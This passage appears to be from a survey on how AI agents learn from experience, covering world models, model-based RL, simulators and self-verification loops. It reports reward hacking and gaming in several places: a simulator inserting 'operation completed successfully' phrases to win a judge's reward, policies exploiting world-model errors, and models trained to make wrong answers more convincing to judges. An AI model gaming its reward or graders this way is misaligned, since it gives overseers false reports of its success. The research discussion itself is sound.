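An agent can also learn from results without changing its weights. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldMind, a system that uses a predict-act-verify loop. The agent chooses an action and writes down what it expects to happen. After the action, a language model summarizes what happened and checks whether this directly contradicts the prediction. If it does, the model looks back over the session for the cause and writes a rule. For example, an agent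 that expected to put an object on a table from across the room might store the rule that it must walk to the table first. In later tasks, the system retrieves the two stored items most relevant to the current goal. It also stores short summaries of successful sessions.

The agent adds a rule to its memory only when a result differs from what it predicted. A booking agent, for example, would write nothing after a routine confirmation, but it would write a rule if an airline rejected a passport number it had expected to work. *WMLLM* (2026) applies the same idea to training. The model must predict the consequences of its proposed solution before acting, and the prediction error becomes part of the learning signal.

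WorldMind raised GPT-3.5-turbo's success rate from 44.4% to 48.0% in one household simulator and from 43.6% to 48.8% in another. With GPT-4.1-mini, the gains were 8 to 9 percentage points. Both models are now old. In one of the simulators, the GPT-3.5-turbo agent learned to avoid some impossible actions, and failures from them fell from 105 to 67. But it did not always find a way to finish, and failures from running out of time rose from 4 to 30.

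The system needed the check to benefit from memory. On a score that gives partial credit for completed subgoals, the full system reached 58.9, compared with 33.9 without the check and 45.0 for the same prompts with no memory. Storing raw records of successes gave 36.0. Rules that aren't supported by a failed prediction are mostly the model's guesses, and the agent then follows them in every similar task. The comparison with 45.0 somewhat overstates the system's advantage, though, because a standard agent with different prompts averaged about 55 on the same tasks.

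### Beliefs that no observation contradicts

All of these methods learn about actions that the agent has tried. Suppose the booking agent can send customers to an island by two routes. Route A gets them there on time 60% of the time and route B 90%. The agent has the right figure for A but believes that B gets them there on time only 10% of the time, perhaps because the clerks' records of B come from a week of strikes. The agent is greedy, meaning that it always picks the route it thinks is better.

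The agent sends the next thousand customers by route A, and about 600 arrive on time. Every record is accurate, and the estimate for A becomes more precise. No prediction fails, so a predict-act-verify loop has nothing to correct. If the agency tests the agent's forecasts against its own bookings, the forecasts will look excellent. But about 300 people have missed an appointment they would have made by route B, and the agent's belief about B has not changed.

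Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains, a player's beliefs in such an equilibrium only have to fit the feedback the player receives, so they can be wrong.

A few trials of route B would correct the agent's belief. Suppose it holds that belief as firmly as if it had seen one success in ten trips. After n trips by route B, with the usual nine successes in ten, its estimate is (1 + 0.9n)/(10 + n), which passes 60% at the seventeenth trip. But by the agent's initial estimate, each trip lowers the chance of arriving on time by 50 points, so a greedy agent will not make even the first. If the belief were true, the seventeen trips would make eight or nine more people late. An agency might accept those delays, but nobody should explore this way where one failure can't be undone.

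In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when a greedy learner gets stuck. They define a decoy as a false account of the options that recommends a worse option but is right about how well that option works. For example, if A works 60% of the time and B works more often, then "A works 60% of the time and B 10%" is a decoy. They prove that if the learner starts with one trial of each option and its assumptions allow for a decoy, then with some probability p it chooses the worse option forever. Its expected loss therefore grows every round by at least p times the difference between their success rates.

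If the agent chooses between the two routes by simple averages, p is at least 6%. That is the probability (0.6 × 0.1) that the trial of A succeeds and the trial of B fails. The average for B is then zero, and the average for A can never fall to zero after one success, so the agent never tries B again. In general, p can be very small, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real agents get stuck.

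A greedy learner does well if no decoy is possible. For example, if the agent knew that the two success rates add up to 150%, it could infer from A's 60% success rate that B works 90% of the time. Variety among customers can also help, because some may have needs that make route B look better even to a mistaken agent, and their trips then provide the missing data on B. Slivkins and colleagues show that relying on this variety works for some kinds of problem but not for others.

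Early experience deals with coverage by making the agent try actions that it would not have chosen. In one customer service benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed the tool that the expert had used, so that the model had to pick another. But these trials reach only one step away from the expert's path. They also require returning to the same situation repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one. A travel agency, for example, can't buy nine different tickets for one customer to compare the results. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, used both failed and successful sessions to train models to predict text environments, because the failures contain actions that the successes don't. They found that the benefit to agents depended critically on how wide a range of behaviour the data covered.

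### When an accurate record misleads

A transition records what the agent could see, which may not be all that happened. Zhang and colleagues mention web forms that appear to go through without showing whether each field was correct. If the booking agent misspells a surname, the airline's page still displays "Booking confirmed", and the problem appears at the airport three weeks later. The record accurately shows what the page displays after a misspelling, but a model trained on it will learn that misspellings are harmless unless somebody connects the problem at the airport to the misspelling.

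Hidden facts also limit how well an agent can predict. Li and colleagues give the example of a closed drawer, whose contents determine what happens when the agent opens it. After fine-tuning, a Qwen model predicted the next state in ALFWorld exactly 99.87% of the time, but it was given a full description of the starting state, including such hidden details. In WebShop, where much of the state stays hidden, its accuracy was 79.05%. WebShop's pages are also more varied, so hidden facts account for only part of the difference. Sometimes the information exists but never reaches the model. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the full state of a realistic environment may not fit into a prompt, and a fixed selection can omit the evidence that determines the result.

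Old records can also become wrong. Suppose the agent has seen route A succeed in 600 of 1,000 trips, and then a new timetable cuts the success rate to 20%. After another hundred trips, the overall average is still 56%. Counting recent trips more heavily fixes this but makes the estimates noisier. Ren and colleagues argue that rules in a memory are easier to update than a model's weights, which seems right, but the agent still has to notice that a rule is out of date. An agent that avoids an airline because its website once rejected hyphenated surnames won't find out when the airline fixes the website, because it no longer tries to book there.

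The agent may cause the change itself. Researchers call a prediction performative when it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the road with the predicted jam. Suppose a connection through a small airport works 90% of the time when the agency sends nobody there. The higher the agent's forecast p, the more customers it sends and the longer the queues become, so the true rate is 0.9 − 0.6p. A forecast of 90% produces a rate of 36%. If the agent learns from this and forecasts 36%, the queues shrink and the rate rises to 68%. The next forecast of 68% is too high again, though by less. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles at about 56%, where it matches the result.

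A match between an agent's prediction and the observed result is not always a good sign. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence the data, but also shows that they are often undesirable. For example, a booking agent might forecast that a customer will cancel, give the better seats to other people, and record a correct forecast when she cancels because of her worse seat.

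## Learning from experience imagined by its own world model

Observed transitions are reliable but slow to collect. A booking agent has to buy a ticket and wait for the trip before it learns whether a connection works, while a world model fitted to earlier trips can generate thousands of imagined ones. Practising on these can cut the real experience an agent needs by a factor of ten, but only if the model accurately predicts the results of the agent's current actions.

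### The loop

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, describe a version of the loop that much later work builds on:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores each transition with its reward.
2. A training process fits the world model to the stored transitions, so that it predicts both the next state and the reward.
3. The policy starts from a stored real situation and acts inside the world model for k steps, which produces an imagined rollout.
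4. The training process updates the policy on the imagined transitions.
5. The agent goes back to the real environment with its new policy, and the loop repeats.

The rollouts add no new information, but they let the policy make many more updates from a small set of real records without overfitting to them. Janner and colleagues made between 20 and 40 policy updates for each real step, more than ordinary reinforcement learning can usually sustain. Rollouts also follow the current policy, whereas the stored records come from older versions of it.

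### How a policy exploits its model

Suppose that twenty connections each work 70% of the time, and that the world model estimates each one's success rate from ten real trips. The estimates are right on average, but a policy trained in the model will choose the connection with the highest estimate. The highest of twenty such estimates averages 94%, although the chosen connection still works only 70% of the time.

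This is a mild case of model exploitation, in which a policy learns to depend on errors in its world model. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever scores well in the model, including actions whose value the model overestimates. Here the policy only becomes overconfident, but it would also make the wrong choice if one of the other connections were better.

Returning to the real environment corrects this kind of error. After ten more trips on the chosen connection, its estimate falls to about 82% on average, and the policy may switch to another that looks better. The agent tries options it overestimates and so collects the data that corrects those estimates, but it doesn't do this for options it underestimates, such as the island route that the greedy agent never tried.

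*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a mismatch between two goals. The model is trained for average accuracy over the recorded situations, but the policy's performance depends on the worst model error it can reach and exploit. The paper proposes a game in which an adversary searches for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its value in reality, while the model learns to eliminate that difference. This targets the errors a policy could exploit, but the adversary still needs real data to estimate a policy's value in reality.

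A world model can be wrong without being exploitable. If it underestimates every connection by 20 points, it still ranks them correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines a world model as exploitable if some policy π has a higher expected return than another policy π′ in the model but a lower one in reality. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the model's ranking of all policies matches their ranking in reality, or every policy has the same value in the model or in reality.

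That theorem proves only that a reversed pair exists, not that training will find it or that the loss would be large. The same paper derives a planning horizon within which a weaker form of exploitation cannot occur, which is one argument for keeping rollouts short.

### A guarantee that guarantees nothing

Janner and colleagues tried to work out how far an agent can trust an improvement that it sees only in its model. Their bound uses these quantities:

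- η[π] is the true expected return of the new policy π, meaning the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ.
- η̂[π] is the expected return of the same policy in the world model.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- r_max is the largest possible reward in one step.
- ε_m is the model error. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next state and reward are from the true ones, on average over the states that the old, data-collecting policy visits. If this average differs between time steps, ε_m is the largest.
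- ε_π is the policy change, the largest difference in any state between the action probabilities of the new policy and the old one.

Both errors use total variation distance, which is the biggest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Theorem 4.1 states that

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − [ 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ) ].

If the new policy gains more in the model than the amount in brackets, it must also improve in reality.

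The proof uses the old policy as an intermediate step because the model error was measured under that policy. It first compares the new policy with the old one in the real environment, then compares the old policy in the real environment with the new one in the model. Both comparisons include the policy change, which gives the term 2ε_π. In each comparison, the difference can grow at every step, so at step t it is at most t times the per-step difference. Summing over all the discounted steps gives the factor γ/(1 − γ)². The older analysis of imitation has the same quadratic growth.

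With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and small errors of ε_m = 0.01 and ε_π = 0.05, the first term is 2 × 0.99 × 0.11 / 0.0001 = 2,178 and the second is 4 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 20, so the penalty is about 2,200. The largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound therefore guarantees only that the agent's true return is at least some number below −2,000, which is uninformative. Even if the policy hadn't changed, the penalty would be 198.

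### How long a rollout should be

The penalty is so large partly because Theorem 4.1 assumes that the agent imagines whole sessions. Janner and colleagues instead use branched rollouts, which start from a real situation in the records and run for only k steps. An agent can then practise the last hour of a difficult trip without imagining the days before it.

Choosing k involves a trade-off. With short rollouts, the policy trains mostly on situations that an older policy got into. Longer rollouts move towards situations that the current policy would reach, but they accumulate more of the model's errors. Theorem 4.3 puts both costs into one formula:

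η[π] ≥ η_branch[π] − 2r_max [ γᵏ⁺¹ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m′ / (1 − γ) ].

Here η_branch[π] is the return under the branched scheme, and ε_m′ is the model error in the states that the current policy visits. With the same discount and policy change as before, the bracket becomes

500 × 0.99ᵏ + 100 × k × ε_m′.

Adding one step to the rollout lowers the first part by 5 × 0.99ᵏ and raises the second by 100 × ε_m′. The extra step therefore reduces the total as long as 0.99ᵏ is greater than ε_m′/0.05, the ratio of the model error to the policy change.

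| Model error under the current policy | Best rollout length | Bracket | Penalty (twice the bracket) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 160 steps | 260 | 520 |
| 0.04 | about 23 steps | 489 | 978 |
| 0.06 | 0 steps | 500 | 1,000 |

The penalties are still far above 100, so this isn't a usable guarantee either. The formula can still help choose a rollout length, but the best length is very sensitive to model error. Raising the error from 1% to 4% cuts the best rollout from 160 steps to 23, and at 6% the agent shouldn't use the model at all.

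The advice depends on the model's error under the current policy, which the agent can't measure from its old data. If it knows only the error under the old policy, it should assume for safety that the error is now as high as ε_m + 2ε_π. That is always more than ε_π, so the best rollout length is always zero. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the error grows. They trained a model on one policy's data and tested it on later policies without retraining it. The error rose as the policies moved further from the original, but it rose more slowly when the model was trained on more data.

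They then approximate ε_m′ as ε_m plus ε_π times the measured rate of growth. Suppose the old error is 0.01 and the policy change is 0.05. A growth rate of 0.6 gives a current error of 0.04 and allows 23 steps, while a rate of 1 gives 0.06 and allows none. A travel agency would have to check its model's accuracy on the trips the agent now tries to book, because accuracy on the trips the clerks used to book could be excellent and still be irrelevant.

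### Short rollouts and ensembles in practice

The practical method trains an ensemble of seven neural networks as the world model, each on a different random resample of the records. At every step of a rollout, the software picks one of the seven at random to make the prediction. The networks mostly agree where records are plentiful but tend to make different mistakes where records are scarce, so a policy can't easily exploit any one network's mistakes.

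Janner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots, comparing their method with soft actor-critic, a standard method without a world model. On Ant, a four-legged walker, their method did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. A one-legged hopper learned from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time. For the hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning.

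They also checked for exploitation by comparing the hopper policy's return in the model with its return in the environment. The two were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Short rollouts seem to give a policy little opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

A fixed rollout length doesn't account for the model being more accurate in some situations than in others. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, end each rollout when the networks' predictions differ by more than a threshold. A booking agent could then imagine a long series of trips through an airport it had often used, but stop as soon as a rollout reached one it had hardly used.

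Their bound compares a rollout in the model with the same rollout in reality. If the model error is at most 0.01 everywhere in the trusted region, the penalty for a ten-step rollout is about 1.0, well below the largest possible return of 9.6 over those steps. But the bound depends on the true error, which the agent can't observe, so the method uses disagreement among the networks instead. Seven networks trained on records from the same week of strikes may agree with one another and all be wrong about an ordinary week. The method also needs real transitions to fit the networks and supply starting points for rollouts.

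*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that picking a network at random at each step adds variation that the real environment doesn't have, and that this variation builds up along the rollout. Its method, Infoprop, removes the extra variation, tracks how much model error has corrupted the rollout so far, and ends the rollout when the corruption is too great.

Short rollouts and measures of uncertainty cannot make up for a model that has learned the wrong thing. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested methods of this kind on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks that uses the same physics engine as the earlier tests. Adding imagined transitions made performance significantly worse in most of the tasks. In seven of the fifteen, the method of Janner and colleagues did no better than a random policy, even though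 its rollouts were only one step long.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, found two causes. First, the model learned to predict states and rewards together, and the state values were on a much larger scale, so training neglected the rewards. In the task they examined most closely, the model predicted rewards close to zero whatever the robot did, so the policy trained mostly on imagined data with almost no reward. Second, the model predicted the change in the state instead of the new state, which made its predictions far less certain in these tasks.

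Rescaling the targets and directly predicting the new state fixed much of this, and the repaired method beat soft actor-critic in five of the seven tasks. Two variants that filter or reject uncertain transitions failed in the same way until they got the same repair. The original method had looked reliable because its tests happened not to expose the fault.

### Language models as simulators

An agent that works with web pages, terminals and search engines needs a world model that predicts text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two such models, trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of real environments. Each model predicts what the terminal, website or tool would return, given the history and the agent's next action.

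To measure accuracy, the team collected 2,170 real responses and had another language model compare each one with the prediction. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.71 out of 100, against 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 54.74 for the Qwen model it started from. Its score for simulating a search engine was only 37.82, although no other model did better on this task, which depends on current web content that a simulator doesn't have.

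Agents can still benefit from practising in such a simulator. The team expanded a small number of real sessions from OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose agents, into 4,000 simulated tasks. Training on these raised a smaller Qwen agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the gain depended on the simulator's quality.

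Simulation without further guidance did little for agents that use software tools. On Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 applications, it lowered the success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the team gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, the rate rose to 36.1%. On MCPMark, another test of tool use, the rate rose from 21.5% to 24.6% without instructions and to 33.8% with them. The instructions specified which errors to inject, but they also came with a summary of the hidden state behind a real session, such as the contents of a database. Some of the gain may therefore come from real information that the simulator would otherwise have had to invent, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the error instructions.

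For search, the team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of invented facts. An agent trained only in these worlds improved from 34.0 to 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of filling in tables from the real web, while training with a live search engine reached 45.6. The simulator was instructed to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent learned to open the pages, and its visits rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. The agent trained with the live engine often found enough in the results, and its visits fell to 1.5. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the simulator was more realistic. The habit of opening pages carried over to the real web, and because every fact in the fictional worlds was invented, the agent had no reason to remember any as true.

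The world model can also learn to raise its reward without making better predictions. When the team used a language model's score as part of the reward, the world model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. A booking agent that practised in such a world model might learn that badly completed forms go through. To prevent this, the team added code-based checks and had the language model require exact matches wherever only one output could be correct.

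Another approach is to run quick operations for real and simulate only slow ones. *DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) does this for agents that analyse data and train machine learning models. It predicts the results of slow operations with a model trained on about 8,000 transitions from real execution. On 21 machine learning competitions, attempted three times each, an agent trained this way won a medal in 9.5% of attempts, up from 4.8% before training. An agent trained with real execution won a medal in 11.1% of attempts, which is one more medal in total. The paper reports a 14-fold speed-up in training, but the training times it lists are 277 and 335 minutes.

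The model behind this system was 95.0% accurate at predicting whether a piece of code would run. It correctly predicted which of several solutions would perform best only 51.8% of the time, about the same as language models without this training. An agent can safely use such a model to avoid crashes, but a policy that relied on it to choose between working solutions would be guessing. The definition of exploitability concerns the ability to rank, which a model can lack even when its average accuracy is high.

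### Simulations that confirm a first guess

An agent may also consult a world model before it acts, without training on the result. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested how well agents do this, using nine models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 on four kinds of task, including games and robot manipulation. The world model was an exact copy of the environment, in which an agent could try an action before each move. Building such a copy requires full access to the environment's state.

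Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator than without it, one did the same, and two improved by a point or two. Requiring the agents to simulate first lowered average performance further. Since the simulator made no errors, the problem was how the agents used it. Many got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without making progress, and agents that ran more simulations tended to succeed less often. All of these models are now old, and stronger ones may do better.

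The same models also answered questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Simulation helped mostly by confirming a guess the model had already made. But if the guess was wrong, the generator could still produce a plausible scene that matched it, which increased the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

Suppose a customer wants to go to Portland, and the booking agent assumes she means the one in Oregon. It simulates the trip with its world model and gets a sensible itinerary. It would have got an equally sensible one for Portland, Maine, so the simulation is no evidence for either. Qian and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that an agent should instead simulate several hypotheses and keep the one that best fits what it has observed. If the customer mentioned driving up from Boston that morning, only the Maine trip fits. The deciding information comes from her message,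 and the simulations only help the agent notice that it matters.

### Comparing several imagined actions

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method with a similar structure, but it compares actions instead of hypotheses. At each step, the agent proposes up to eight actions. A language model predicts the immediate result of each one, and an evaluator gives each prediction a score C between 0 and 100, based on progress and risk, where lower is better. Each action then gets a weight proportional to e^(−C/λ), with λ = 10. If two actions have scores of 10 and 40, their weights are 95% and 5%. A final controller, also a language model, receives the predictions and weights and chooses what to do. The agent carries out that action and starts again from the real result.

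With the open model Gemma-4-26B, this method solved 65.7% of 134 ALFWorld household tasks on the first attempt, compared with 20.1% for a standard agent and 32.8% for the best competing method. With a smaller Qwen model, however, the standard agent did slightly better on ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks, scoring 34.4% compared with 32.2% for this method.

Comparing actions explains only a small part of the gain on ALFWorld. When the agent could propose just one action, it still solved 60.4% of tasks, seven fewer tasks than when it could compare several. The method is also slow, taking 6.7 seconds per step compared with 0.5 for the standard agent.

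Lu and colleagues prove that the expected cost of the chosen action exceeds that of the best possible action by at most the sum of four terms: the controller's departure from the weights, the gap between the best action proposed and the best one possible, 2ε, and λ log N. Here ε is the largest error in the predicted costs and N is the number of proposals. With eight proposals, the last term is about 21. If the predicted costs can be off by 10, the third term adds 20, so these two terms alone total 41 on a scale of 100. A perfect world model would remove only the 2ε term, and it would not help the agent choose a good action it never proposed.

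The system improves its predictions by storing real transitions in memory, along with rules drawn from its prediction errors. It updates this memory only after an action in the real environment, so an imagined result can influence the next choice but is never stored as a real transition. Without memory, the agent solved 56.7% of ALFWorld tasks. Adding only the world model's memory raised this to 68.7%, but on ScienceWorld the same addition lowered success from 38.9% to 36.7%.

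## Checking its own answers before training on them

An agent can also write many answers, check them, and train only on those that pass. This can turn a model that is usually wrong into one that is usually right, but only if the check catches the mistakes the model tends to make.

### Generate, check, keep, retrain

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early version that many later methods resemble. They had questions with known answers but almost no worked solutions. They gave GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write out its reasoning and an answer to each question. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them, and used the new model to write the next batch. They started each round of training from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting.

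On its own, this loop stalls because the model gets no training signal from problems it can't solve. For those problems, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that reasoning as though the model had never seen the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% when it was trained on the answers alone. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% when trained on answers alone.

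The check covered only the final answer, so it also passed bad reasoning that happened to reach the right one. A random guess on a question with five options is right a fifth of the time. Some of the accepted explanations only restated the question. Sampling more varied solutions let more bad reasoning through, and in arithmetic the model's intermediate steps eventually became meaningless. A booking agent that marks fares "refundable" or "not refundable" would have the same problem, since a coin toss would be right about half the time.

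In *STaR*, the correct answers came from outside the model. In the autonomous stage, the agent needs some other way to check its answers, and that check will sometimes be wrong.

### How accurate the check has to be

Suppose the booking agent answers questions about fare conditions and is right 30% of the time. A verifier, meaning any check that accepts or rejects an output, passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 270 right ones and 70 wrong ones pass, so 79% of the kept answers are right. If the verifier instead passes half of the wrong answers, 350 of them get through and only 44% of the kept answers are right. If it passes right and wrong answers at the same rate, the share of right answers stays at 30%, so the check doesn't help.

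Keeping only the answers that pass a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t is the share of right answers that pass and f is the share of wrong answers that pass. That factor is 9 for the better verifier and 1.8 for the worse one. If training reproduces the kept answers exactly and the verifier's error rates stay the same, each round multiplies the odds again. Accuracy reaches 97% after two rounds with the better verifier and 82% after four with the worse one.

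Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same pattern in a mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer and let J = t − f. Then p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. A noisy check slows learning without lowering the accuracy that the model finally reaches. In experiments, Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

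This result assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that the better verifier always accepts one mistake, reading "refundable as travel credit" as "refundable", and catches every other one. After the first round, 79% of the kept answers are right, as before. But the remaining wrong answers all contain the mistake it accepts, while it still rejects a tenth of the right answers at random, so J falls from 0.8 to −0.1. After fourteen rounds, most of the kept answers are wrong. An error rate measured before training therefore poorly predicts how a verifier that always accepts one mistake will perform in later rounds.

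### What a model can gain from judging itself

The most readily available verifier is the model itself. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful it is by the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the model's answers after the check has filtered or reweighted them, minus the accuracy of all its answers. In the fare example, the gap is 49 points for the better verifier, 14 for the worse one, and zero for the one that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

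They measured the gap in open models, with 128 answers to each question. On maths problems, checking their own answers usually helped the larger models but not the smallest ones. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size, even though the largest, 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly. This makes sense, because recognizing the right date of a treaty takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

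Sudoku should be an ideal case for self-checking, since a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. The same 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles without checking and about 26% with it. Smaller models in the same family gained essentially nothing, so even a check that is easy in principle may be too hard for some models.

The gap also shrank to almost nothing after two or three rounds of training, regardless of the model's size. Over those rounds, the models became less likely to get at least one of many attempts right. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognize some rare correct answers, so training removed them. Some of the early improvement came from learning to write answers in the required format rather than from better reasoning, which is why two of the models improved by more than the gap.

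*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains a model's improvement without outside information as sharpening, which means moving probability towards the responses that the model already rates highest. A model writes one word at a time, so it can miss a response that it would rate highly as a whole. Suppose it starts with word A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each full response has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with word B and then uses one particular continuation 90% of the time, which gives that response a probability of 36%. Picking the likelier word at each step leads to A and a 6% response, while comparing finished responses finds the 36% one.

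In one form of sharpening, the model writes several responses to each prompt and trains on the one to which it gives the highest probability. Huang and colleagues tested the selection step on seven models and six tasks, with 50 responses per prompt. It often beat picking the most likely word at each step. But the model can only select a response it has generated, so the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the average of 1/π(y* | x), where y* is the most probable response to prompt x. If that probability is one in a million for every prompt, the average is a million. Methods that deliberately explore unusual responses can sometimes do better.

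Sharpening extracts what the model already contains and adds no new facts, so, like majority voting, it can strengthen a wrong answer as easily as a right one. He and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong.

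Rewards for confidence also have side effects. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, since repeated words are easy to predict. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that such rewards help models with only basic training but do little for models already trained to follow instructions. For majority votes, Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove in a simplified model that rewarding variety can keep the right answer among the samples but can't correct a wrong majority.

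### From proof checkers to language-model judges

The strongest verifiers follow fixed rules that don't depend on the model. For example, He and colleagues note that an integral is hard to find but easy to check numerically at a few points. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step of a proof, so persuasive writing doesn't help a false step pass. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as stated, and someone still has to check that the statement means what they intended.

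Test suites are weaker because they run a program only on the cases somebody thought to include. Rad and colleagues point out that tests get sparser as programming tasks get harder, and that models increasingly write the tests. A model that writes both the program and the tests may overlook the same case in both.

Results from the environment are also independent of the model, but they often cover only part of the task, as with the misspelt surname. An agent can also exploit the rule that turns results into rewards, as Composer did.

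Another language model can judge almost anything, including whether an apology to a customer sounds sincere, but it has no fixed rules to apply. The quality of its judgments depends heavily on what the developers ask it to do. When training *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team asked a judge which of two responses came from the real environment. If the model's prediction was nearly identical to the real response, the judge had no good basis for choosing, so it often rejected excellent predictions. Training with this reward made little progress.

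A model can judge its own answers well if checking them is a simple procedure. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. Training an instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model with its own verdicts as the reward raised its score from just above 60% to over 80%. The version without instruction tuning learned with one wording of the checking prompt but not with another.

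*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that a model can still collapse when a verifier checks its answers, because over many rounds it drifts towards whatever the verifier rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper gives a bound under which the true reward is at most √(2ε) below the reward the verifier reports, where ε measures how far the verifier departs from the truth. With ε = 0.02, a reported reward of 0.95 means a true reward of at least 0.75. The bound depends on a good estimate of ε, though, and training can push a model towards answers on which the verifier is much less accurate than it was in testing.

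### When errors become more convincing

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, answer school maths problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy, measured against the withheld correct answers, stayed at about 20%.

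The judge was slightly useful at first. By the arithmetic above, about 28% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 21% of all answers. After training, those figures were about 21% and 20%, and J had fallen from 0.31 to 0.06. Rad and colleagues' result about noise no longer helps here, because training against the judge removed most of the difference that learning depends on.

Other models fell for the same errors, even though they had played no part in the training:

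| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three required to accept | 44% | 55% |

Requiring three judges to agree would work well if their mistakes were unrelated. Zhou thinks they are all influenced by how plausible an answer looks, so when one accepts a wrong answer, the others tend to accept it too. Training directly against the panel made the problem worse, and the panel ended up accepting 73% of the wrong answers. This can happen even when the model isn't trying to please its grader, although reinforcement learning can teach it to do that too.

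The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution and reject doubtful answers, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. A judge that works independently can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate. This judge solved 93% of the problems when allowed to reason, which limits false acceptances to about 7%.

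This would help the booking agent less, because it would usually misread "refundable as travel credit" the same way when judging and accept the wrong answer. Solving the problem first can also make a weak judge less accurate. This happened on programming tasks with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Zhou's main result comes from conditions that make the failure more likely. The model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. When it was allowed to reason, accuracy was about 84%, and the judge overstated it by only 9 points. The overstatement can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small on tasks the model nearly always gets right, but it could be larger on harder ones. In a repeat with Gemma as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose in three of five runs without any gain in accuracy.

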